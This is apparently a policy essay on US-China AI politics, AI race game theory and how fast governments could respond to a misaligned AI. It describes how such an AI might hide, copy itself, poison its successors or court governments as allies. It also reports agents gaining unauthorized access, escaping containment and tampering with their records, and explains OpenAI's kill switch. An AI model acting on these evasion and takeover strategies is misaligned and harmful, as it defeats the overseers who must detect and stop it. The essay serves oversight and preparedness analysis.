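Trump also rejected the slowdown that Amodei and other chief executives had called for in September. Instead, on September 29, he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general and told agencies to do the same, so the name does not imply that the accord covers only AI far beyond human ability.) Each company promised technical controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee these measures. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

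Part of the accord does treat AI itself as dangerous. The companies promised to work to keep their models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", as models from OpenAI and Anthropic had done that year. But they accepted no limit on how capable their models may be or how soon they may build new ones. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump described the technology that day as a contest with a winner, a loser and probably no second place. He also backed a rapid expansion of data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

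Trump's position on working with China changed several times that autumn. American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue while he was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). At a summit in Washington that week, he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A week later, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

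Within days, Trump returned to Washington and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super", but he gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that he was under pressure from technology outages, which had already led him to replace the White House's cyber director. A president who changes his mind this often could still come to see AI as the main danger, but he could also quickly drop the guardrails.

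The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting concerned war. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement. If both sides keep to the agreement, a machine is less likely to start a war between them. But an AI that gained power by making companies and governments depend on it would not break the agreement.

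American chip controls target China. The United States lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, only under license. In November it tightened the rules and extended them to overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent called an American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump's cabinet was divided even on chip controls. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had favored selling American chips to China, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule for his department, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

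Some members of Congress see AI itself as the threat. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat like Casar, has called for the same two measures and says they can't wait until 2027. To override a veto by Trump, supporters of such a bill would need two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. That would take many Republicans, whose voters often put competition with other countries first.

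### What Beijing fears

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system, from development to use.

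At the White House in September, Xi similarly said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*).

On paper, the Chinese position comes closer to treating AI as the threat to survival. But China is behind in both models and chips, and a country that is behind gains when the country ahead slows down, so Xi would have a reason to talk this way whether or not he believed it. Roytburg also reports that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. China has regulated chatbots since 2023, but largely to control their political content. A law that made Chinese companies delay their best models would be much better evidence of what the leadership fears than an essay or a speech, because China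 would be giving something up.

### When a pause is in a country's own interest

The usual explanation for why neither government stops is that a government that stops alone falls behind, just as an AI company would. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) used game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to show that this is true only under certain conditions.

In the model, two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or to pause and put safety first. Four things affect the choice. The capability gap is how far one state is ahead. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 (coming second is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). *C* is how bad the states think losing control of superintelligence would be. Technological uncertainty, σ, makes it harder to predict who will win.

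A state that wins safely scores 1, and a state that loses to a safe winner scores 1 − *W*. If the winner loses control, both states score −*C*. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and a winner that paused has none. A state's expected score is therefore

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

where *s* is the state's own level of safety and *r* is its rival's. Each is 1 for pausing and 0.85 for racing.

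Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races alone wins about 82% of the time, because its rival is spending time on safety. (The formula is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5*e*^−*B*), where *B* = 0.15 ÷ σ = 1.5.)

Now suppose both states think that losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good, so *C* = 5. A state that races alone can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5), or 0.08, while one that pauses along with its rival can expect 0.5. So a state that trusts its rival to pause should pause too. But if the rival races, the state can expect −0.33 from racing and −0.43 from pausing, so it should race.

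The table shows one state's scores for this and two other values of *C*.

| Perceived cost (*C*) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

These are three of the four "worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe. Below a *C* of about 1.6 (Preemption), each state does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 (Trust), each wants to match the other's choice. Above 8.9 (Safe Harmony), each would pause even if the other raced.

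The fourth world (Subversion) requires one state to be ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, since it would still win 62% of the time if it paused and the rival raced. The state that is behind should race, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. When *C* is above 3.6, both should pause.

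In the model, the leader has the least to gain from racing and is the first to find a pause worthwhile. This counts against Trump's argument that the United States should not slow down because it leads China.

When the winner takes everything, coming second scores 0 in the model, so *C* measures how much worse it would be to lose control of AI than to lose to the rival. Someone who thinks Chinese domination would be nearly as bad as extinction has a *C* close to 0 and should race. During the Cold War, people who felt this way about communism said "better dead than Red". If coming second were less terrible, with *W* at 0.7, the thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. So anything that made the two countries less afraid of each other would make a pause easier, even if nobody became more afraid of AI.

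### Where the model is too simple

The model's biggest limitation for our question is that both states have the same *C*. Suppose instead that one puts it at 5 and the other at 1. The second state will race whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, will race too, despite its belief in the danger. If the first state's *C* were 10, it would pause alone, but the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 15% to about 12%. In this model, one government's recognition of the danger does very little to reduce it until the other government shares that recognition. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that differing beliefs would affect the results and leave them to future work.

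The model also uses the 15% figure in two ways. Roussel and colleagues chose it as the level of risk, a rough middle value from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary enormously. But the same number determines how much faster a racing state goes. Raising the risk to 30% therefore makes pausing less attractive in the model, even though the danger is greater. The *C* at which each of two equal states would pause regardless of the other rises from 8.9 to about 21. This happens because the model assumes that a riskier race is also a much faster one, which might be true, but nobody has measured it.

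The model also makes pausing too effective. A state that pauses can still build superintelligence and faces no risk when it does, whereas a real pause might only postpone the danger. Real governments would also have to check that the other side had paused. The model includes only two states, and Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder with more. They also point out that a president facing an election every four years may not do what is best for the country in the long run, which is close to Schweller's explanation of why states respond too weakly to threats.

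Finally, Roussel and colleagues argue that *C* is rising, and cite open letters, polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that governments began founding that year. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The *Qiushi* essay, which appeared after the paper, is better evidence for their claim.

### Is there a race at all?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question whether China is racing in the first place. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons, and China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who concluded that people connected to the United States, many of them in the technology industry, constructed almost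 all of the story of a race. They also doubt that Washington has consistently behaved like a racer, since it repeatedly loosened its controls on chips for China. (The tighter rules of November came after they wrote this.)

If they are right, the two countries may be in the middle world of the model, where either outcome is stable and a government's choice depends on what it expects from the other. An American official who says China is racing may then help to make it true. Rendall and colleagues warn of three risks from a race. The United States could lose. The race could lead to war, perhaps because one side feared the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Or people could lose control of the AI, in which case neither country would win.

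A country that isn't racing can look much like one that is racing but moving slowly. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, so China might be going as fast as it can. American planners cannot see into Chinese laboratories and have a duty to consider the worse possibility, that China is racing. But they could be wrong either way, and they may start a race if they wrongly assume that one is under way.

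### Experiments on shared disasters

If states agreed that AI was the common enemy, they would still have to share the burden of stopping it. Researchers have studied this problem by having small groups play games for real money, usually to learn about climate change.

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put up to €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, or €20 per student, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise, the whole group risked losing it.

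| Chance of losing everything if the group fell short | Groups that reached €120 | What a student who gave nothing could expect to keep in a group that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 |

When the risk of loss was 90%, a student who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20 instead of an expected €4, yet half of the groups still failed. At 10%, gambling made sense because no one could lose more than €40. People should be less willing to gamble with their lives. But the results suggest that a group that thinks disaster is unlikely will not act to prevent it merely out of caution, and most forecasts of an AI catastrophe are closer to 10% than to 90%.

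Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) then looked at what happens when people don't know how much effort is enough. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had 20 chips to contribute, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each group member. If the group gave too few, each member lost €15. Some groups knew they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely.

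Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed, and groups typically gave fewer than 100 chips, which made the loss certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss reduced cooperation much less.

The reason is how much one more €1 chip is worth to the student who gives it. If a group that needs 150 chips has 149, the last chip saves its giver €15. If the threshold is uncertain and the group already has at least 100, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the giver, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays, so the giver loses 80 cents. The group gains €2 from the same chip, but nobody has a selfish reason to give it.

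Students facing an uncertain threshold also tended to pledge less than they proposed and give less than they pledged. Governments that make speeches about AI risk and sign voluntary agreements are at the proposing and pledging stages.

AI looks much more like the uncertain case, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies or how much safety work would be enough. Any company or country can argue, usually correctly, that one more model will not make the difference.

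A better estimate would help, but perhaps only if it were very precise. If scientists narrowed the range in the experiment to between 145 and 155 chips, each chip in that range would lower the chance of disaster by ten points. That reduction would be worth €1.50 to the player who gave the chip, more than the chip costs. With a range of 140 to 160, each chip would be worth 75 cents, which is less than it costs even with the extra 5 cents. In a second experiment, in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg found roughly this pattern: groups often avoided disaster when the uncertainty was small and almost never when it was large.

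These were students playing for the price of a meal, and none of them had a rival who might conquer them if they gave too much. But they also had no diplomats, inspectors or sanctions to help them. A treaty that punished countries for cheating would change the incentives considerably.

### People who would take the AI's side

Nobody in those experiments wanted the disaster to happen. In a contest with a misaligned AI, some people might actively defend it.

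Some people would defend a misaligned AI because they gained from it, like the owners and employees of the company that sold it. Others would defend it because they trusted it. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested, some describing it as a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. As far as anyone knows, the model had done nothing to organize the protests. More than a billion people now use AI, and if one in a thousand of them would defend a system they liked, it would have a million supporters.

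Still others might think the AI had rights. In a 2023 survey by Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues, one in five American adults believed that some AI was already sentient, or able to have experiences, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. The year before, Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that one of the company's chatbots was sentient and tried to get it a lawyer, and Google later fired him.

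Most researchers thought Lemoine was wrong, but someone who makes the same claim about a later system might be right. There is a serious moral argument against destroying a being that can suffer, and a hostile AI could use it whether or not it could suffer itself. One partial answer is to make shutdown reversible, which would make it easier to agree to. In 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models, so that it could in principle run them again.

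An AI could also look for allies among governments. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagines an AI sending copies of itself to foreign governments and promising to help them dominate the world. Gloor thinks it would choose governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain". A government that was losing a war or expected a rival to crush it might accept.

### Tlaxcala's choice

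Something similar happened in Mexico after Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, far too few to conquer the Aztec empire. The empire surrounded Tlaxcala, an independent state that it had fought for decades and cut off from trade in salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans first fought the Spaniards, then allied with them.

In the summer of 1520, the Mexica drove the Spaniards out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed more than half of them. The survivors fled to Tlaxcala, where the Tlaxcalans could easily have killed them. Mexica envoys proposed that the two peoples unite against the foreigners, and a Tlaxcalan commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to accept, but the other leaders refused. The next year Cortés had Xicotencatl hanged and besieged Tenochtitlan with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies. The city fell in August.

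The Tlaxcalans knew the rival state next door well, while the Spanish were a small group of strangers with useful weapons who seemed to need their help. They treated the rival state as the threat to their survival, and for the next few years that was a reasonable judgment. They also won privileges from the Spanish crown, including substantial self-government. But Spain ruled them for three centuries, and most of their descendants died in epidemics that the Europeans had brought.

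The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Smallpox killed a large part of Tenochtitlan's population, including an emperor, so the allies did not decide the war by themselves. The Spaniards also still needed people to farm, mine and fight after the war, which gave Tlaxcala some bargaining power, whereas an AI with capable robots might not need anyone. People today also have advantages that the Tlaxcalans lacked. They have some ability to inspect AI systems, retrain them and cut off their electricity, and they have spent years discussing whether AI might be dangerous.

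### How much unity would be enough?

Humanity may not need to unite, because very few people can build the most capable AI. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. In 2025 researchers at Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a large sample of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Roussel and colleagues use this concentration to justify a model with only two players.

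To stop a dangerous AI system, a government would need to control the data centers that run it, but would not need to persuade the system's users, its admirers or most of the world's countries. Export controls on chipmaking equipment are a partial precedent. The United States restricted sales to China in 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan, the two other countries whose cooperation mattered most, introduced their own controls in 2023 without waiting for a global agreement.

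Governments have built tools for the rivalry, and they could also use some of them against AI itself. To enforce the November rules on renting computing power, officials will need to know who is using advanced chips and where. They would need the same information to find a misaligned system. Trump has said he will not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. If he means it, more of the world's leading AI will run where a single government can order it shut down.

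A small coalition is hard to form because it has to include the United States and China, the two countries most inclined to see each other as the threat. They are the only two essential members, so each can block the other. Having so few decision-makers also helps an AI looking for allies, since it may need to win over only one president or chief executive.

The advantage may not last, either. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today and the number needed falls by two thirds every year, training it will take only about 1,200 chips in four years. A 2020 survey they cite counted 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build AI with general human abilities, and some of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects could not have afforded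 100,000 chips, but quite a few might be able to buy 1,200.

Even without a coalition, a country can share methods for making AI safer. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so a state that found such a method would have good reason to give it away, and its rivals would have good reason to use it. The United States did this during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing a safety method requires less trust than a pause, because the country doesn't have to stop anything or check what the other side does with the method, but it only works if somebody has found a method worth sharing.

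## How late is too late?

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed to act together against a misaligned AI, they could agree too late. Governments need time to recognize the danger and more time to decide on a response, and then the response needs time to work. All three have to fit into the time left before the point of no return:

time to recognize + time to decide + time to act < time left

The clock starts at the first sign that somebody could have acted on. The table applies this condition to three invented cases.

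| Case | Time left | Recognizing | Deciding | Acting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover in weeks | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week late |
| Open struggle over years | 8 years | 6 months | 18 months | 4 years | 2 years to spare |
| Gradual loss over decades | 30 years | 20 years | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years late |

In the first case, people take only two weeks to work out what is happening, but the government takes three more weeks to order a shutdown, and the shutdown comes a week too late. If the government had agreed on a shutdown plan beforehand and needed only one day to order it, it would finish with 13 days to spare.

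In the second case, people can make a lot of mistakes and still act in time. They need four years, about as long as Britain needed to rearm in the 1930s, and they could waste almost two more.

In the third case, gradual disempowerment, nobody treats the problem as an emergency for 20 years, and people don't start acting until year 25. Acting then takes ten years because they have to relearn work that AI has done for a generation. Suppose each year of reliance on AI adds 0.4 years to this task, so people who start in year 25 finish in year 35 (25 + 0.4 × 25). To finish by year 30, they would have to start by year 21.4 (30 ÷ 1.4). With the same five-year gap between recognition and action, they would have to recognize the problem by about year 16. Each year they put off starting makes them finish 1.4 years later.

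### The risk of waiting in the open

The open struggle in the second case would be dangerous for a misaligned AI, because people who know they are in a contest have a reason to mobilize, and a slow contest gives them time to do it. They could stop selling new chips to the AI's owners, take power stations off the AI system and train staff to run them by hand. So delay helps the AI only while people don't realize there is a contest, or while they like what AI does for them too much to interfere.

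Hiding for a long time is difficult. Suppose a hidden AI runs a 30% risk each year of doing something that exposes it. It has about a 17% chance of staying hidden for five years and a 3% chance of staying hidden for ten. Running many copies could add to the risk, since any of them might give the others away. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. (Copies of one model would probably make the same choices, though, so 1,000 of them may be only slightly riskier than one.)

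An AI that people find useful could keep its position for much longer, because it has no secret to keep. But people could switch to a rival system that did the same work, so the AI could count on keeping its position only if it were hard to replace.

### If AI speeds up AI research

A misaligned AI would have a much easier time if it had to wait only a year or two. The wait could be that short if AI took over the work of improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) assesses whether this would compress years of progress into months. The co-authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the paper partly reflects the views of people who are trying to automate the research.

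Better AI systems do more and better research, which produces still better systems. But discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The balance between these effects depends on *r*, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If *r* is below 1, progress fades even after AI does all the research. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at the same pace, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates.

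Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* from three areas of AI research, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Suppose the point of no return is five years of progress away at today's pace, and people need three years to recognize the threat, decide what to do and act. At a constant pace, they have two years to spare. If the pace instead rises steadily to ten times today's over 18 months, those five years of progress take about 17 months, and people act more than a year and a half too late. Fast progress also makes hiding easier, because the AI does not have to hide for as long. With the same 30% annual risk of exposure, it has a 59% chance of staying hidden for 18 months.

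None of this is certain. Researchers have to test their ideas in experiments. If the computing power those experiments need grows in proportion to the size of the largest models, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, however quickly AI thinks of improvements. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains so far are too small to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028, AI will be able to complete research projects that take people months.

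Human institutions would not speed up to match the pace of AI-driven change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that with only 24 hours to decide, the negotiators would have taken a course that was "quite different and filled with far more risks".

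Ordinary rules cause some delays even in an emergency. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the final trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may be partly because the agency has to announce such meetings 15 days ahead.

AI could help people respond faster too, for example by finding security flaws before an attacker does. But Chan and colleagues expect it to help less when the response requires physical work. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and inject the vaccine.

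### What moves the point of no return

The point of no return also comes closer whenever people become less able to switch AI off, for example because they rely on it. A hospital can safely turn off its AI while it still has staff who can do the work without it. Once they have left, it has to choose between keeping a system it distrusts and harming patients. A military that used AI to detect incoming missiles would be exposed to its rivals as soon as it turned the system off. Governments also depend on officials and soldiers, who can refuse to carry out orders. Chan and colleagues warn that automating state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation is needed to seize power.

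AI copies outside anyone's control are harder to deal with than reliance on AI, because deciding to live without AI does not delete them. Suppose a rogue AI's copies double every week. Defenders have to delete more than half of them each week to reduce their number. If they delete 99% of 1,000 copies and then stop looking, the remaining ten become 1,000 again in less than seven weeks. The most capable models need expensive chips, which limits where they can hide, and the chips' owners may notice them. This protection will weaken if models become cheaper to run.

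The third cause is AI doing AI research, which could remove the protection people now get from companies replacing their models often. Chan and colleagues point out that a misaligned system that helped develop its successors could "poison" them, so that each new model kept the old one's goals. As people did less of the research, they would also lose the expertise they needed to notice this.

### Finding out sooner

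Governments have begun to set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has given large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours.

These deadlines run from the time a company learns of an incident, and it may learn of it late. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that on June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI found out on August 11, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on September 10, after another 30 days. A 72-hour deadline would have cut the total from 84 days to 57. (The two state laws do not require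 companies to tell foreign governments, and this incident might not have been serious enough to count under them.)

The laws may also miss AI research inside companies, the activity that matters most in an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues say current rules either do not adequately cover this research or do not say what companies must measure. They want governments to require companies to report regularly how much of the research AI does and how fast models are improving. These figures could give a warning before anything goes wrong.

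Outside evaluators might notice problems that a company misses or prefers not to see. Anthropic announced in October that it would give six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Sam Altman had promised the same kind of access at OpenAI in September, but the agreements OpenAI announced with four organizations in November were narrower.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. This is a good question to study because it is close to the worry about poisoned successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;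 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group, said none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Evaluators also need time to read what they are given. Three outside researchers investigated the attack on Hugging Face, which involved roughly 1,200 agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they thought these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A study lasting months can improve a company's monitoring before a crisis but would be too slow to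 give the first warning of a six-week takeover.

### Deciding inside a company

A company can save time by deciding in advance what it will do. In August, OpenAI described a rule for alerts from its monitoring system. If the responsible teams cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The rule did not work as intended on September 20, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes after the contact, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But Mediafax reports that the run continued for about two and a half hours. In some other cases, when an agent failed to get information from an outside service, OpenAI had taken this as a sign that the agent had not reached the service.

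OpenAI also has a written rule for larger decisions. If a model reaches a critical level of risk, the company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by inventing and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. On July 25, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts said the models that attacked Hugging Face might already have reached it. OpenAI concluded on August 7 that its newer Astra model might have reached it too, and announced its August pause 11 days later. The company that would have to stop is also the one that decides whether a model has reached the critical level.

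### Deciding without knowing who attacked

The research organization RAND tested how American officials might decide in a much worse crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, "Robot Insurgency". Each run lasted about two hours and had 11 to 14 players in the roles of the president's top national security officials. Seven of the 50 players were current or former senior officials, and about two thirds were analysts from RAND or elsewhere.

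In the first turn, players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had happened around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, for reasons nobody knew.

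In the first turn, the players' plans depended on whom they suspected, and the plans were incompatible. If China had attacked, they wanted to treat it as an act of war and move forces to deter or preempt China near Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. If they wrongly blamed China in the first week and prepared to fight it, that help would be very hard to get in the second.

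The players found some steps that made sense no matter who was responsible. They could strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could take these steps before it had fully recognized the danger.

After the second turn, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. They considered options ranging from isolating single data centers to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. But they thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down particular systems, and they were not sure whether to ask civilians to destroy machines. In every run, some players also wanted more AI for cyberdefense. That might be necessary, but it would add to the reliance that makes AI hard to turn off.

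The exercise cannot show how long recognition would take, because its designers chose the week's delay and then told the players the answer. A real intelligence agency might need longer, or might never be sure. The attack was also sudden and deadly, so nobody had to persuade the players that there was a crisis.

RAND's European exercises made that first judgment harder. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, criminals used a fictional AI model for a growing number of cyberattacks, and players struggled to decide when to call the attacks a national crisis. The state had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the developer meant admitting its own failure.

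### Plans that have to exist beforehand

Governments could avoid some of these arguments by planning for several kinds of crisis at once. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) applies a method from defense planning. It collects very different scenarios and identifies what a government would have to be able to do in each, rather than predicting which crisis is most likely. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself to rented servers, the government would need to know who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and who could legally order the servers shut off.

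One study listed 65 capabilities that governments might need in loss-of-control scenarios and rated 13 of them. All but one generally had to be prepared in advance, because a competent government could not improvise them quickly enough. Some scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them. If each of those 12 independently had a 90% chance of being ready, a government would have only a 28% chance of having them all.

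Mengesha and colleagues made the ratings themselves, with at most two for each capability, and say they treat the results as tentative. Their most practical advice, which does not depend on the exact numbers, is that governments should name a lead institution for each kind of crisis now and check which companies and foreign regulators it would need to work with. This requires few resources and could speed up decisions by days or weeks. They also point out that the new reporting laws assume somebody in government can act on the reports.

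### Stopping within 35 seconds

Stopping an AI can be very quick if it is still on its developer's computers. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September incident. In November, OpenAI announced a new system, which its *Control Room* says can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

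*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how Control Room works. Each research job has an ID number, and every time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. OpenAI stops a job by withdrawing its permission. This can take up to 35 seconds to work because recent permissions are stored to handle the volume of requests, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request, so an AI could not keep working by disabling it.

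This is an improvement on September's two and a half hours. It covers OpenAI's research systems, while the company uses separate controls for its public products. But it cannot stop a copy running on someone else's servers, and a model that people rely on would be hard to turn off no matter how fast the switch is.

### The longest delay

Recognizing a problem has usually been the slowest step inside AI companies. A company can now stop a model in seconds, but OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover the Australian incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to find an incident of its own. These systems were not known to be following a long-term plan to stay hidden, although Chan and colleagues report that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own records.

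The longest delay anyone has measured in governments is the time they take to decide. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) distinguishes failures to detect a danger from failures to act on one, and its clearest example of a failure to act is nuclear weapons. The danger of atomic bombs was clear after August 1945. The United States proposed international control in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected its terms and had its own bomb by 1949. The first effective treaties came only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

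No decision about AI has been faster yet. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). That is quick for a lawsuit, but a lawsuit does not stop a model from running. If an AI hid well, people could take even longer to recognize the threat than to decide how to respond, and nobody can measure how long a successful deception would last.

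Deciding is also the delay that governments can do most to shorten in advance. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing measures now, such as ways to pause particular AI research in data centers, and activating them as evidence emerges. A legislature could authorize an agency to order such a pause once AI progress passed a certain speed. Legislators would still have to agree on that speed and on whom to trust to measure it. If agreeing took three years, they would have to start at least three years before the order was needed, even if the agency could act in one day.
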